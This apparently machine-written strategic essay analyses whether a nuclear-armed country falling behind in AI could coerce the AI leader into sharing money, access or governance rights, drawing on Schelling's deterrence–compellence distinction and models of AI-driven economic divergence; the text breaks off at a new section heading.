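# Nuclear threats and the demand for a share of AI gains

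## Deterrence, compellence and what a laggard might demand

Nuclear coercion is the use of nuclear threats to influence another state's actions. Governments have used such threats mainly to deter attack and occasionally to press for concessions. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives nuclear coercion a new application, because a country that fell far behind in AI, and with it in wealth and conventional military strength, could still have missiles that can destroy its rival's cities.

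Suppose the government of such a country, the laggard, demands that the state or bloc furthest ahead in AI, the leader, pay it a tenth of the leader's AI income each year or face nuclear war. Suppose instead that it threatens to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. The same missiles back both threats, and carrying out either would probably ruin the laggard too. But the leader can comply with the threat against invasion by continuing to do nothing, while complying with the payment demand requires it to act every year.

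### Schelling's distinction

In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling used "deterrence" for a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something, and coined "compellence" for a threat meant to make an adversary do something. Both are forms of coercion, which leaves the final decision to the target. As the military historian Tami Davis Biddle explains in *Coercion Theory* (2020), this distinguishes coercion from brute force, where the stronger side takes what it wants whatever the other side chooses. A laggard cannot take the leader's AI income by brute force, so the leader has to choose to pay.

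Schelling thought that a demand to stop something already under way is much like compellence, because the target must change course and the threatener must choose when to apply pressure. On Schelling's account, a demand that the leader shut down a running AI project is compellent, even though it sounds like a prohibition.

Deterrence and compellence differ first in who has to act. A state that deters sets up its position, which Schelling compared to a trip-wire, and waits for the invader to decide whether to touch it. A laggard that sends the payment letter is trying to compel, so if the leader carries on as before, the laggard has to act. Schelling observed that compellence often means hurting the target until it complies, which works only if the side doing the hurting can bear it for as long as that takes. A blockade can meet this condition, but a nuclear strike cannot, because nobody quite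 believes a threat to launch one unless others act, and after the launch the damage is done. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy got around this difficulty by placing warships around the island, so that Moscow had to decide whether its freighters would sail into them. A laggard would need a comparable step against an AI leader, one that creates pressure at once and that the laggard can sustain.

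A compellent threat also needs a deadline. A deterrent threat such as "if you invade" can stand for decades without a date, but a demand to pay is empty without one. The deadline must give the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. A yearly levy is hard to extract this way, because a nuclear crisis lasts days or weeks while the payments would run for years. Schelling wrote that for "payment of tribute over an extended period" the threatener needs a pledge, a guarantee or a hostage, or else a threat that it can repeat. He cited British airmen who bombed the villages of rebellious Arab tribes and demanded human hostages along with a fine, partly so that they could enforce the terms later without more bombing.

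The two sides may also disagree about what counts as compliance. Both can see whether an army has crossed a border, but "a tenth of AI income" has no equally clear boundary. It might mean the sales of AI companies, or also the profits of a drug maker whose laboratory runs on AI, or the wages that every other firm has saved by using AI. Schelling compared demands for results to an extortionist's "Get me money." Such demands leave the method to the victim, but the two sides can argue endlessly over whether the victim has delivered. He added that a threat is clearer when it is physically connected to its aim, as troops stationed in Berlin were to the defence of Berlin. A missile aimed at a city has no such connection to a levy on software, so the threat itself doesn't show where the demand would end.

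Any threat needs an assurance, a believable promise that compliance will end it. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that standing still is safe. In deterrence, each day without an attack confirms the assurance. A leader that hands over a tenth of its AI gains has no such proof, because the laggard still has its missiles after the first transfer and could demand a fifth the next year. Schelling noted that ordinary blackmailers have the same problem, and he saw little besides a long record of keeping one's word that could make such a promise convincing in advance.

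Compliance with a compellent threat is also easier to see than compliance with a deterrent one, and so more humiliating. A leader that does not invade never has to admit that it was considering an invasion, but one that starts sending money after a nuclear ultimatum has submitted in public, and the loss of face may hurt it more than the loss of the money. Schelling recalled that the American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, but held that the United States could not let itself be forced to evacuate it. The threatener can reduce the humiliation by keeping the demand vague or private, so that the target can present its payment as aid or trade. But a vague demand makes it even harder to tell what would satisfy the threatener.

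It is disputed whether these differences make compellence harder than deterrence. Strategists commonly infer that they do, and Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 2* (2025), a set of course notes on deterrence, treats the point as settled. But Military Strategy Magazine recounts that by the 1980s critics had begun to doubt that a threat is harder to make work just because it is more active. They also doubted that anyone can easily show why either kind of threat succeeded. When deterrence succeeds, nothing happens, and there can be many reasons for that. According to the magazine, it is equally unclear why the Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević complied with NATO's demands in 1999. Schelling himself warned readers not to push the contrast between passive and active threats too far.

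### Money, access and a say in the rules

"A share of AI gains" could mean three quite different things, and Schelling's points bear on each of them differently.

Money is the simplest demand to describe. The leader could send a fixed sum, a percentage of some tax, or shares in its AI companies. A first transfer could arrive within days, which suits the pace of a crisis, and the laggard can check the amount. But if payments are spread over years, the leader has to decide each year to continue them and can stop at any point. A single large payment avoids this problem but gives the laggard no share of later growth.

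Access means use of the AI systems or of the chips and data centres that run them. It can be revocable or irrevocable. If the laggard's ministries and firms use a model on the leader's computers, the leader can cut them off within hours. If the leader hands over a copy of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), it cannot take the copy back, but the copy becomes outdated as newer models appear, and the laggard needs its own hardware to run it. Governments already worry about depending on access that others can revoke. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal points out that large technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

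Governance rights would give the laggard a vote on how the leader develops AI, a veto over certain steps, or the right to send inspectors. The leader can grant these rights quickly on paper, but the laggard learns whether the leader will honor them only when it votes against something the leader badly wants, or when its inspectors ask to see a system the leader would like to hide. Inspectors also need enough expertise to understand what they see, and a country far behind in AI may have few people with that expertise. Still, a veto could protect the laggard from dangers that no amount of money would offset.

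With all three demands, the government that receives the letter may not own what is demanded, a complication absent from Schelling's Cold War examples. According to Segal, American private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. To comply, Washington would have to tax companies or order them to open their systems, which might require legislation and have to survive court challenges. Schelling cautioned that a government does not decide as a single person does, and that the people who feel a threat most keenly may not have the power to give in. A short deadline makes that problem worse.

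### Survival, belief and shared risk

Neither letter carries much weight unless the laggard has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear strike and still answer with a devastating one. Otherwise the leader could destroy the laggard's missiles first. Nuclear Policy 101 illustrates the point with American bombers in the Philippines in 1941. The United States had sent them to deter Japan, but parked wing tip to wing tip they were an inviting target, and Japan attacked them. Soon after Hiroshima, the strategist Bernard Brodie drew the lesson for the atomic age that a security programme must first guarantee the ability to retaliate.

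A threat is credible to the degree that its target believes the threatener would carry it out. Schelling held that a threat to fight for one's homeland is believable almost without being stated, while threats about anything abroad have to be made believable. On this view, the invasion letter is more credible than the payment letter, which concerns wealth that the laggard never had. But the laggard's government might come to see exclusion from AI as a danger to the country's survival and say so. How badly each side wants what is at stake also matters a good deal, and Biddle holds that determination usually decides a coercive contest more than raw power does.

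States may try to strengthen a doubtful threat by automating the decision to carry it out. *Armageddon on Autopilot*, by Schwartz and Horowitz, describes a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the general public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with a nuclear strike if they helped Estonia. When an automated system was to carry out the threat, participants found it more convincing and were more likely to back down. The result has limited bearing on the payment letter because the crisis was imagined and Russia demanded that NATO countries stay out, which is deterrence in form even though it served a conquest.

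A government can also use brinkmanship to press a demand that would not justify deliberate suicide. It raises the risk of nuclear war rather than threatening to start one deliberately. Each time it puts forces on alert or sends them close to the other side's, it adds some chance that an accident or a misjudgement will start a war that neither side wanted. Both sides face the same danger, and each hopes that the other will give way first. The highest probability of war that a side would accept before giving way is its critical risk. Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, says that the American politician Adlai Stevenson coined the word brinkmanship after Dulles had spoken in a magazine interview of going "to the brink". Dulles described his approach as deterrence, while China described it as nuclear blackmail.

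### Leaders and laggards in late 2026

Segal describes the AI world as bipolar, dominated by the United States and China. The United States produced forty notable AI models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had about 15 percent. These figures are more than a year old, and they measure models and machines, which need not translate directly into income or military strength. Segal warns that if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, the followers may never catch up.

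Schwartz and Horowitz count nine countries with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge its arsenal. Seven of them trail the United States and China in AI. Britain and France are American allies and have friendlier ways to ask for access, but Russia and North Korea are American adversaries and have few such options. India is one of Segal's middle powers, which hope to gain an edge in some part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent. China is second in AI today, but if the American lead widened it would become a laggard with an unusually large arsenal, which Schwartz and Horowitz expect to grow from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035.

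News searches to late November 2026, one general and one on Russia, found no nuclear-armed government that has officially linked its arsenal to a share of AI gains. These searches were limited and would miss a private demand from one government to another.

Russian statements from that month show that the two subjects are still far apart. On 23 November the Russian news agency TASS publicised an article by Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, on when Russian doctrine permits a pre-emptive nuclear strike. According to Ta Nea's *Προειδοποίηση Μεντβέντεφ* (2026), he named danger to the state's existence and unacceptable damage to the country, and listed a massive non-nuclear attack from the air or space among the possible causes. Like those in the invasion letter, these are conditions for responding to harm. In Ta Nea's account Medvedev was speaking of military threats,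 though "unacceptable damage" is loose enough that a government could try to stretch it to cover economic ruin.

Three days later President Vladimir Putin addressed an AI conference in Moscow. He had once said that whichever country led in AI would become master of the world. According to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026), he now said that owning even the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. He called for Russian models, so that the country would not again find that someone "presses a button and everything stops working". Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) adds that he complained about the rising cost of the most advanced models and proposed an updated national strategy. Both outlets are close to the Russian government, so they are a fair guide to its public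 line.

Governments have made one official connection between AI and nuclear weapons, and it concerns who may decide on a launch. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) counts as modest progress. The agreement does not address how AI's profits are divided.

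## The view that an arsenal protects a country but cannot collect payments

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that whether the winner of the AI race will rule the world depends on whether AI breaks nuclear deterrence. People who write about the race often assume that the winner will rule. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If the leading country could use AGI to disable every rival warhead, it would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute from everyone else. Otherwise, its rivals could still destroy it, so it would have to leave their home territory alone.

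Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether arsenals will survive, but give reasons to think that they might. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines. The weapons are not networked, so an attacker cannot hack them directly, although it might hack the systems that carry launch orders. Better sensors would still have to pick out a submarine's engine noise through churning seawater. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, lists arguments on both sides, including that even artificial superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

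Even if the laggard's arsenal survives, it protects only what the laggard would credibly fight a nuclear war for. Goldstein and Salib argue that American nuclear weapons failed to deter Russia from invading Ukraine because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States, and Americans would not risk a Russian counterstrike over it. They expect that if China won the AGI race, the United States could likewise hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It would lose the power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory. Schelling similarly thought that the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 because Hungary did not seem worth the risk, regardless of which side a war would have hurt more.

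Goldstein and Salib do not discuss a laggard that demands money, but their reasoning covers it. AI income that a country has never had is a weaker reason for nuclear war than a friendly state or a sea lane. The protection itself is still worth a good deal. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with the two analysts, gives the example of North Korea, which resists coercion although the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times its economic weight. (North Korea also held out before it had the bomb, so its arsenal cannot be the whole explanation.)

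### After the leader refuses

If the leader refuses the demand in the payment letter, the laggard can either live without the share or launch its missiles and be destroyed in return. On an invented scale, the laggard scores 100 with the share, 80 without it, 10 under foreign occupation and 0 after a nuclear exchange. Launching would take the laggard from 80 to 0 and would not win it the 20 points that the share is worth. A larger demand therefore gives the laggard no more reason to launch after a refusal. The leader can work this out too, so it can refuse with some confidence.

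Schelling found the same difficulty in the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, and his mate laughs because a dead man can't tell them. Similarly, the country leading in AI could not pay a levy if a nuclear attack had destroyed it.

If the laggard is invaded, it will fall from 80 to 10 whatever it does, so by launching it gives up only the last 10. A purely calculating government might still surrender, because 10 is more than 0. But anger, duty or the hope that a strike would halt the invaders could easily outweigh so small a difference, and an invader cannot rule them out. Schelling remarked that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had stayed up all night checking the calculations. A missed payment is unlikely to provoke a similar response.

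Governments sometimes carry out threats that harm their own country so that others will believe their next threat. That motive doesn't apply to a nuclear threat over AI gains, because a country that had been through a nuclear exchange would have few demands left to make.

*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the closing chapter of a book on coercion by the political scientist Reid Pauly, borrows a distinction from Kenneth Oye that helps separate the two letters. An extortionist creates a link between two otherwise unrelated issues, while someone who explains describes a link that already exists, because one side's action would make a particular response in the other side's interest. The invasion letter is close to an explanation, because the leader would expect a violent response to an invasion even if the laggard had never written. Without the payment letter, nobody would expect the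 laggard to fire missiles because the leader kept its own income.

The strongest challenge to these scores is that 80 may be far too high for a country without advanced AI. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear Fallacy* argues that governments see defeat in the AGI race as a loss of sovereignty and as worse than mutual destruction, which therefore no longer deters them. A government that scored exclusion at 5 would lose less by launching than a government under invasion would. Some leaders may well come to think this way. But exclusion is slow, so a government that expects to be dependent in ten years still has strong reason to wait another month rather than destroy itself tonight. Launching would not give it AI either. And if exclusion did endanger the state, its government would more naturally demand an end to the danger than a tenth of the leading country's income. A demand for payment therefore becomes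 less likely as the threat becomes more believable.

The argument so far concerns an outright threat to strike. A threat that only raises the risk of war requires less of the laggard. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that resolve matters more than the balance of power in such contests.

### Collecting every year

Even if the leader pays once out of caution, the levy falls due again each year. Collecting twenty payments could mean twenty nuclear crises, and the laggard would risk war in each. The leader could also change its mind before any of the nineteen later payments.

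The leader could also pay a little less. It might send 9 percent instead of 10, or send the full amount three months late and blame its parliament. Few people would believe that the laggard would start a nuclear war over the missing 1 percent, and once the laggard has accepted 9, the leader can try 8. An ordinary creditor can charge interest or seize property in proportion to the debt. The laggard has fallen behind in wealth and conventional strength, so it has few proportionate penalties, and a nuclear attack would be far too severe for the offence. Nuclear deterrence has a similar weakness against small encroachments on a country's security, but in those cases the defender loses something of its own at each step.

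The payments may also strengthen the country that is making the threats. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on coercion, considers a hypothetical American promise of economic aid for every year in which the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe. Keeping the promise would require continuous action, and the aid could strengthen the Soviet Union and perhaps encourage the attack. AI income could likewise pay for more missiles. The notes add that one can also argue for making a dissatisfied power so comfortable that it would not want to destroy the existing order. A leader might share some of its gains for that reason. But it would choose the amount and terms itself, and could do so without believing that the laggard would ever launch.

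### Why the first payment might invite a second demand

Paying makes sense only if it makes the payer safer. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that scholars and governments have concentrated on making threats believable and neglected the assurance that a target who complies will not be punished anyway. Steps that make a threat more credible tend to make this assurance less credible, a trade-off he calls the assurance dilemma.

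Pauly distinguishes two fears that might keep a target from complying. The target may expect to be punished anyway, or it may expect to escape punishment this time but then face new demands. Scholars have long treated the second fear as a commitment problem. A concession can weaken the target, as when Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications by giving up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938. It can also give the target a reputation for giving in. Pauly cites Finland's 1939 war against the Soviet Union, which Finland could not expect to win, as an attempt to avoid such a reputation.

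The leader should have little fear of being attacked right after it pays. A laggard that has just received its money has even less reason to launch than before, and launching would still bring its own destruction. Pauly expects promises between equals to be more believable because each side can punish the other for breaking them, and the two sides here may be close to equal in their capacity to destroy. But the leader's missiles do little to prevent a second demand. If it would be absurd for the laggard to start a nuclear war over a refused payment, it would be just as absurd for the leader to start one over a new demand.

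The laggard then faces an assurance dilemma. Its government has to look reckless to convince the leader that it would accept destruction over a tenth of the leader's income, but looking reckless makes it harder for anyone to trust that it would stop at a tenth. Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that believable assurances depend on power and on a reputation for restraint. A nuclear ultimatum about money is unlikely to earn a government that reputation.

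Pauly also examines why assurances break down even when the coercer is sincere. The two sides may have several disputes, so the target may settle one and then face the same threat over another. A leader that paid the AI levy might still face the laggard's nuclear threats over territory or sanctions. Other coercers may also make demands. If all seven nuclear-armed states that trail the United States and China successfully demanded a tenth, the leader would lose 70 percent of its AI income. Finally, a concession can reveal information that changes what the coercer wants. If the leader opened its books so that the levy could be calculated, the laggard would see how much more it could take.

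A target that expects demands to keep growing may fight instead. According to Dale Copeland's account, which Pauly draws on, Japan offered the United States concessions in August 1941, after Washington restricted its oil, and President Roosevelt responded by adding two conditions. In late November, when Japan's negotiator was ready to comply, Roosevelt made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that nothing they did would end the embargo, and they went to war. Pauly acknowledges that no theory of coercion fully explains that decision. Still, if a country as outmatched as Japan could conclude this, a leader with far greater resources would have less reason to keep paying.

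Pauly's evidence comes mainly from attempts by strong states, above all the United States, to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In the AI case the economic positions are reversed, because a laggard would be pressing a richer leader. Pauly also writes that he has not explored the debate over whether states that concede are more likely to be targeted later. The leader's fear of a second demand is reasonable, but Pauly's cases do not show how often one would follow.

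Turkey is an example of a poorer party that did get paid. In 2016, as Pauly recounts, President Erdoğan threatened to put Syrian refugees on buses to Europe, and the European Union provided billions of euros. The money helped house and feed the refugees in Turkey, so the payment itself reduced the danger. A levy on AI would leave the laggard's missiles in place. A laggard could come closer to Turkey's position by asking for money to dismantle some of its warheads, but it would then be trading away its arsenal, which it could do only once.

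The laggard might also lose some of its existing protection by demanding payment. Pauly, in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, warns that compellence can undermine deterrence. The leading country will tolerate a hostile arsenal more readily if it believes that leaving the laggard alone is safe. A demand for payment gives it reason to doubt this and to use some of its AI advantage to find the laggard's missiles.

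### Which share would be easiest to extract

Money, access and governance rights fail these tests to different degrees. A single payment is easier to enforce than an annual levy, though the laggard can still ask for another.

Access on the leader's own computers is harder to enforce than either. The leader could slow the service, withhold the best model or blame a fault, and a country far behind in AI might not notice for months. A copy of a model's weights is easier to enforce, because the leader hands it over once and the laggard can check whether the files run. But the copy could help the laggard improve its weapons or cyberattacks, so this concession resembles giving up the border fortifications, and access is the most likely of the three kinds of share to strengthen the next threat.

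Governance rights vary most in how well a nuclear threat could secure them. Inspections need the leader's continual cooperation, and the inspectors may find more to object to. With a general vote on AI policy, it would be unclear what counts as a violation, and the laggard could hardly threaten war each time it lost. A narrow veto would be easier to enforce. Schelling noted that when a demand is to stop a discrete activity, such as spy flights, the question of how much compliance is enough may not arise, because none of the activity is allowed. A ban on AI systems built to track the laggard's submarines would have some of that clarity, though the laggard would struggle to verify it. Once the ban was in place, the leader could comply by simply not building or using such systems. Because these systems threaten the arsenal itself, a nuclear threat to enforce the ban would be more believable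 than a threat about revenue, but the ban would bring the laggard no income.

### Handing over the launch decision

The best reply is that the laggard might arrange for refusal to lead to war automatically, so that its government's reluctance to launch would no longer matter. Schelling took this idea seriously. He cited the chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks safely past the London police because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who seized him, and French commentators who proposed putting their country's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control. British survey participants found an automated nuclear threat more convincing, which suggests that such a device might have some effect.

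Goldstein and Salib describe several versions. A government could let more commanders order a launch, so that killing the president would not stop retaliation. It could build a "dead hand" that fires the arsenal unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals. A weaker state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil, hoping that fear of nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate after many explosions, would deter an enemy with perfect missile defences. Goldstein and Salib call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because they raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. They present the measures as a last resort for a country that fears domination by AGI or the loss of its arsenal. A country seeking income has much weaker reasons to adopt them.

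Retaliation for an attack can be triggered by physical events, though the signs are imperfect. Sensors can detect nuclear explosions, and a missing signal can indicate that a government has ceased to exist. Accountants would have to determine whether the leader had paid a tenth of its AI income. Actual threats of automatic retaliation have usually concerned military events. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if Western tanks moved on Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". President Kennedy's warning in October 1962 concerned any nuclear missile launched from Cuba. Schelling doubted that the United States should rely on performances like Khrushchev's, but he found Kennedy's threat not entirely incredible.

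A device that enforces a levy would also fire if a yearly payment did not arrive, so a court order, a banking failure or a disputed election could set it off. If each year's payment had a 1 percent chance of failing for an innocent reason, the chance of at least one failure over thirty years would be about one in four. A government facing conquest might accept that risk, but it is hard to see why one that could otherwise live in peace would accept it for extra revenue.

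The device must also be impossible to switch off. An attack that kills the government may leave nobody to override it, but after a missed payment the government is still alive and has every reason to override it, and the leader will expect it to. Schelling thought an adversary would always suspect that the threatener would find a way to offer "one more chance". Handing the decision to military commanders does not remove the problem, because an officer who would retaliate for the destruction of his capital city may refuse to bring about his country's destruction over a late payment.

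If the laggard somehow built a machine that nobody could stop, it would face the assurance dilemma again. Pauly warns that a coercer who strengthens a threat can lose control over whether to carry it out. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam and had the raid prepared to make the threat more credible. The city surrendered, but his order to hold back reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of bombs. The laggard would likewise be unable to call off its machine in return for a compromise, or for a payment that arrived an hour after the deadline.

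The leader could attack before the laggard finished building such a device, and the prospect of permanent extortion would give the leader a stronger motive to do so. The leader could also bind itself first by passing a law against nuclear ransom payments. A legislature can repeal a law, so this commitment would be imperfect too, but the laggard would have to decide whether to switch on a machine that might destroy the laggard itself the next time a payment came due.

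## Dominance without an attack: growth, persuasion and small steps

A country that leads in AI might come to dominate a nuclear-armed rival without ever attacking it. It could grow so rich that the rival hardly matters, use AI to change what people in the rival country want, or gain its advantages in steps too small to fight over. An invasion begins on a particular day, so the defender knows when to carry out a nuclear threat. Without an attack, the rival's government would have to decide which event should trigger its threat.

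### Outgrowing everyone else

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for complete world domination. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country ahead in AI could gain such a lead through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. He calls his conclusions tentative and sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily, so he does not consider what a nuclear-armed country that had fallen behind might do.

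In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If American output is eight times Britain's today and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times Britain's in a century. Davidson thinks AGI that could also do physical work would change this. Today a country cannot quickly turn spare output into more workers, but with AGI it could build more computers and robots, and their output could be used to build still more. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

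His charts use a simple equation for growth of this kind:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. The equation assumes that an economy's growth rate equals k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. As t approaches 1/(kY0), output in the formula grows without limit. No real economy could do that, so the equation can describe only the years before physical limits slow growth.

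Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and the laggard with 40. They don't trade with each other or copy each other's technology, and k is 1/1800. At first the leader grows at 3.3 percent a year and the laggard at 2.2 percent, an ordinary difference between two countries today.

| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
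| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 29.7 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end. In the first fifteen years, the leader's share rises by only seven percentage points. Between year 27 and year 29.7, its output grows tenfold, while the laggard's grows by less than a fifth.

If the laggard's government cares mainly about how its own people live, then at every date in this table waiting is better than launching a nuclear war. Its country gets richer every year and ends up nearly three times as rich as it began. A nuclear war in year 15 would destroy an economy of 60 to prevent a future in which that economy reaches 118.

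Governments also care about relative power, and the laggard's steadily declines. A laggard that spent 5 percent of its output on its arsenal in year 29.7 would be spending about 6 units. The leader could match that with a thousandth of its own output, and might be able to afford missile defences or submarine tracking that the laggard could never overcome. A far-sighted government could reasonably fear this even while its people were doing well. But the leader does nothing in year 28 that it was not already doing in year 27, so no particular event would prompt the government to act on that fear.

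### What the leader would have to block

The worked example leaves out trade, which Davidson shows changes which countries can outgrow the others. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. If the United States stayed at its present quarter of world output, the countries producing the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The leader, alone or with partners, therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

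Davidson finds it plausible that the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. (The American share is now about a quarter, so it cannot itself rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from one to three to eight to three, the share would be 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. This suggests that, for a laggard outside that bloc, large trading partners may protect its economic position better than missiles do.

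Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country is self-sufficient. Chips are made in steps spread across many countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making them. In one of Davidson's scenarios, a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards, and if growth was very fast it would soon make up the loss. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible. The leader might also use its strong position to negotiate trade terms that let it keep outgrowing other countries. Neither a gradual separation nor a one-sided trade agreement looks much like an act of war.

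Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy technology that the leading country had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Foreign customers can train their own models on the outputs of a model they have paid to use, and take apart any chip or robot they buy.

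The leader's companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. AI supplies cognitive work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labour, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson imagines German workers building robots in German factories with instructions from American AI systems. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales and accept a lower national income in exchange for a larger share of world income.

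Copying may help less if the laggard is very far behind. If the leader's AI does research a hundred times faster than people can, a robot design will be long out of date by the time human engineers have spent a year taking the robot apart and reproducing it. Engineers with good AI systems of their own would need much less time. Copying therefore protects a close follower better than a distant one, and a nuclear arsenal doesn't turn a distant follower into a close one.

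Davidson's last objection is that forming a dominant bloc sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally wealthy people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent any part from breaking away. But it might still make some of the leader's smaller partners sympathize with the laggard, since they could be excluded next.

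He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power at home and used obedient AI systems to run the government might also try this.

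This conclusion gives the laggard a more specific act to object to than the worked example did, because an export ban has a date, a published text and a government's signature. But a refusal to sell takes nothing the laggard already owns. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips for years without any publicly known nuclear threat in response.

Davidson also considers unclaimed resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would dominate economically. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take nearly all of these resources or only about 60 percent. Even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent. Growth driven by new technology must eventually stop, after which other countries can catch up, but a country that had claimed 90 percent of the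 solar system while it still had 90 percent of world output could keep its lead.

### Whether an early lead would last

Davidson reasons mostly from simple cases. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, builds a fuller model of two competing blocs. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and the hardware they have to run it. The report defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself so strongly that the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter.

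When hardware is plentiful and investment moves quickly, an early lead keeps growing if

βρ > λxλz

On the left, β measures how much the use of AI improves the technology, for example by generating data, and ρ measures how much better technology increases its use. On the right, λx and λz describe how the leads in technology and in use change by themselves. Each is negative when copying or saturation shrinks the lead. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both leads fade quickly, at −0.2, so the right side is 0.04. But β and ρ are both 0.9, so the left side is 0.81 and the gap widens anyway. In another, AI progress stalls. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side 0.0625, and the two blocs converge. A lead can also last if λx is positive, meaning that better AI directly speeds up further AI research.

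Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. The two blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years in 39 to 62 percent of all runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In the remaining runs the gap widened slowly, and after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

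These percentages depend on the inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five eighths of the runs assumed that a technological lead would reinforce itself. Those runs made up 96 percent of the ones that ended with a hundredfold gap. A reader who doubts that AI will greatly speed up its own development should expect far fewer extreme outcomes. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour, and it does not explicitly include trade in goods or services. Sytsma presents the results as scenarios and says that a decisive economic advantage does not by itself let a country compel others. The simulations do support Davidson on the narrower point that copying can be too slow to close a gap, even without an attack.

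Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower intervenes once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong effort to deny the leader advanced chips and slow its construction of infrastructure prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases in which AI did not speed up its own development, but in only about 12 percent of those in which it did. A follower could attempt this only if it controlled something the leader's industry depends on, such as a mineral or a machine. If it waited until the gap was obvious, it might be too late to stop much.

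Segal reports estimates that the United States had about five times China's computing performance in May 2025. In Sytsma's model, the largest assumed advantage would produce a hardware ratio of only about seven to one after two years, so the current gap is already at the upper end of what he treats as a head start. Russia and North Korea are presumably much further behind. But the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so its lead in chips has not yet become anything close to economic dominance. Chip counts may also overstate the US lead over a follower that copies well, as DeepSeek did.

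### Changing minds in the rival country

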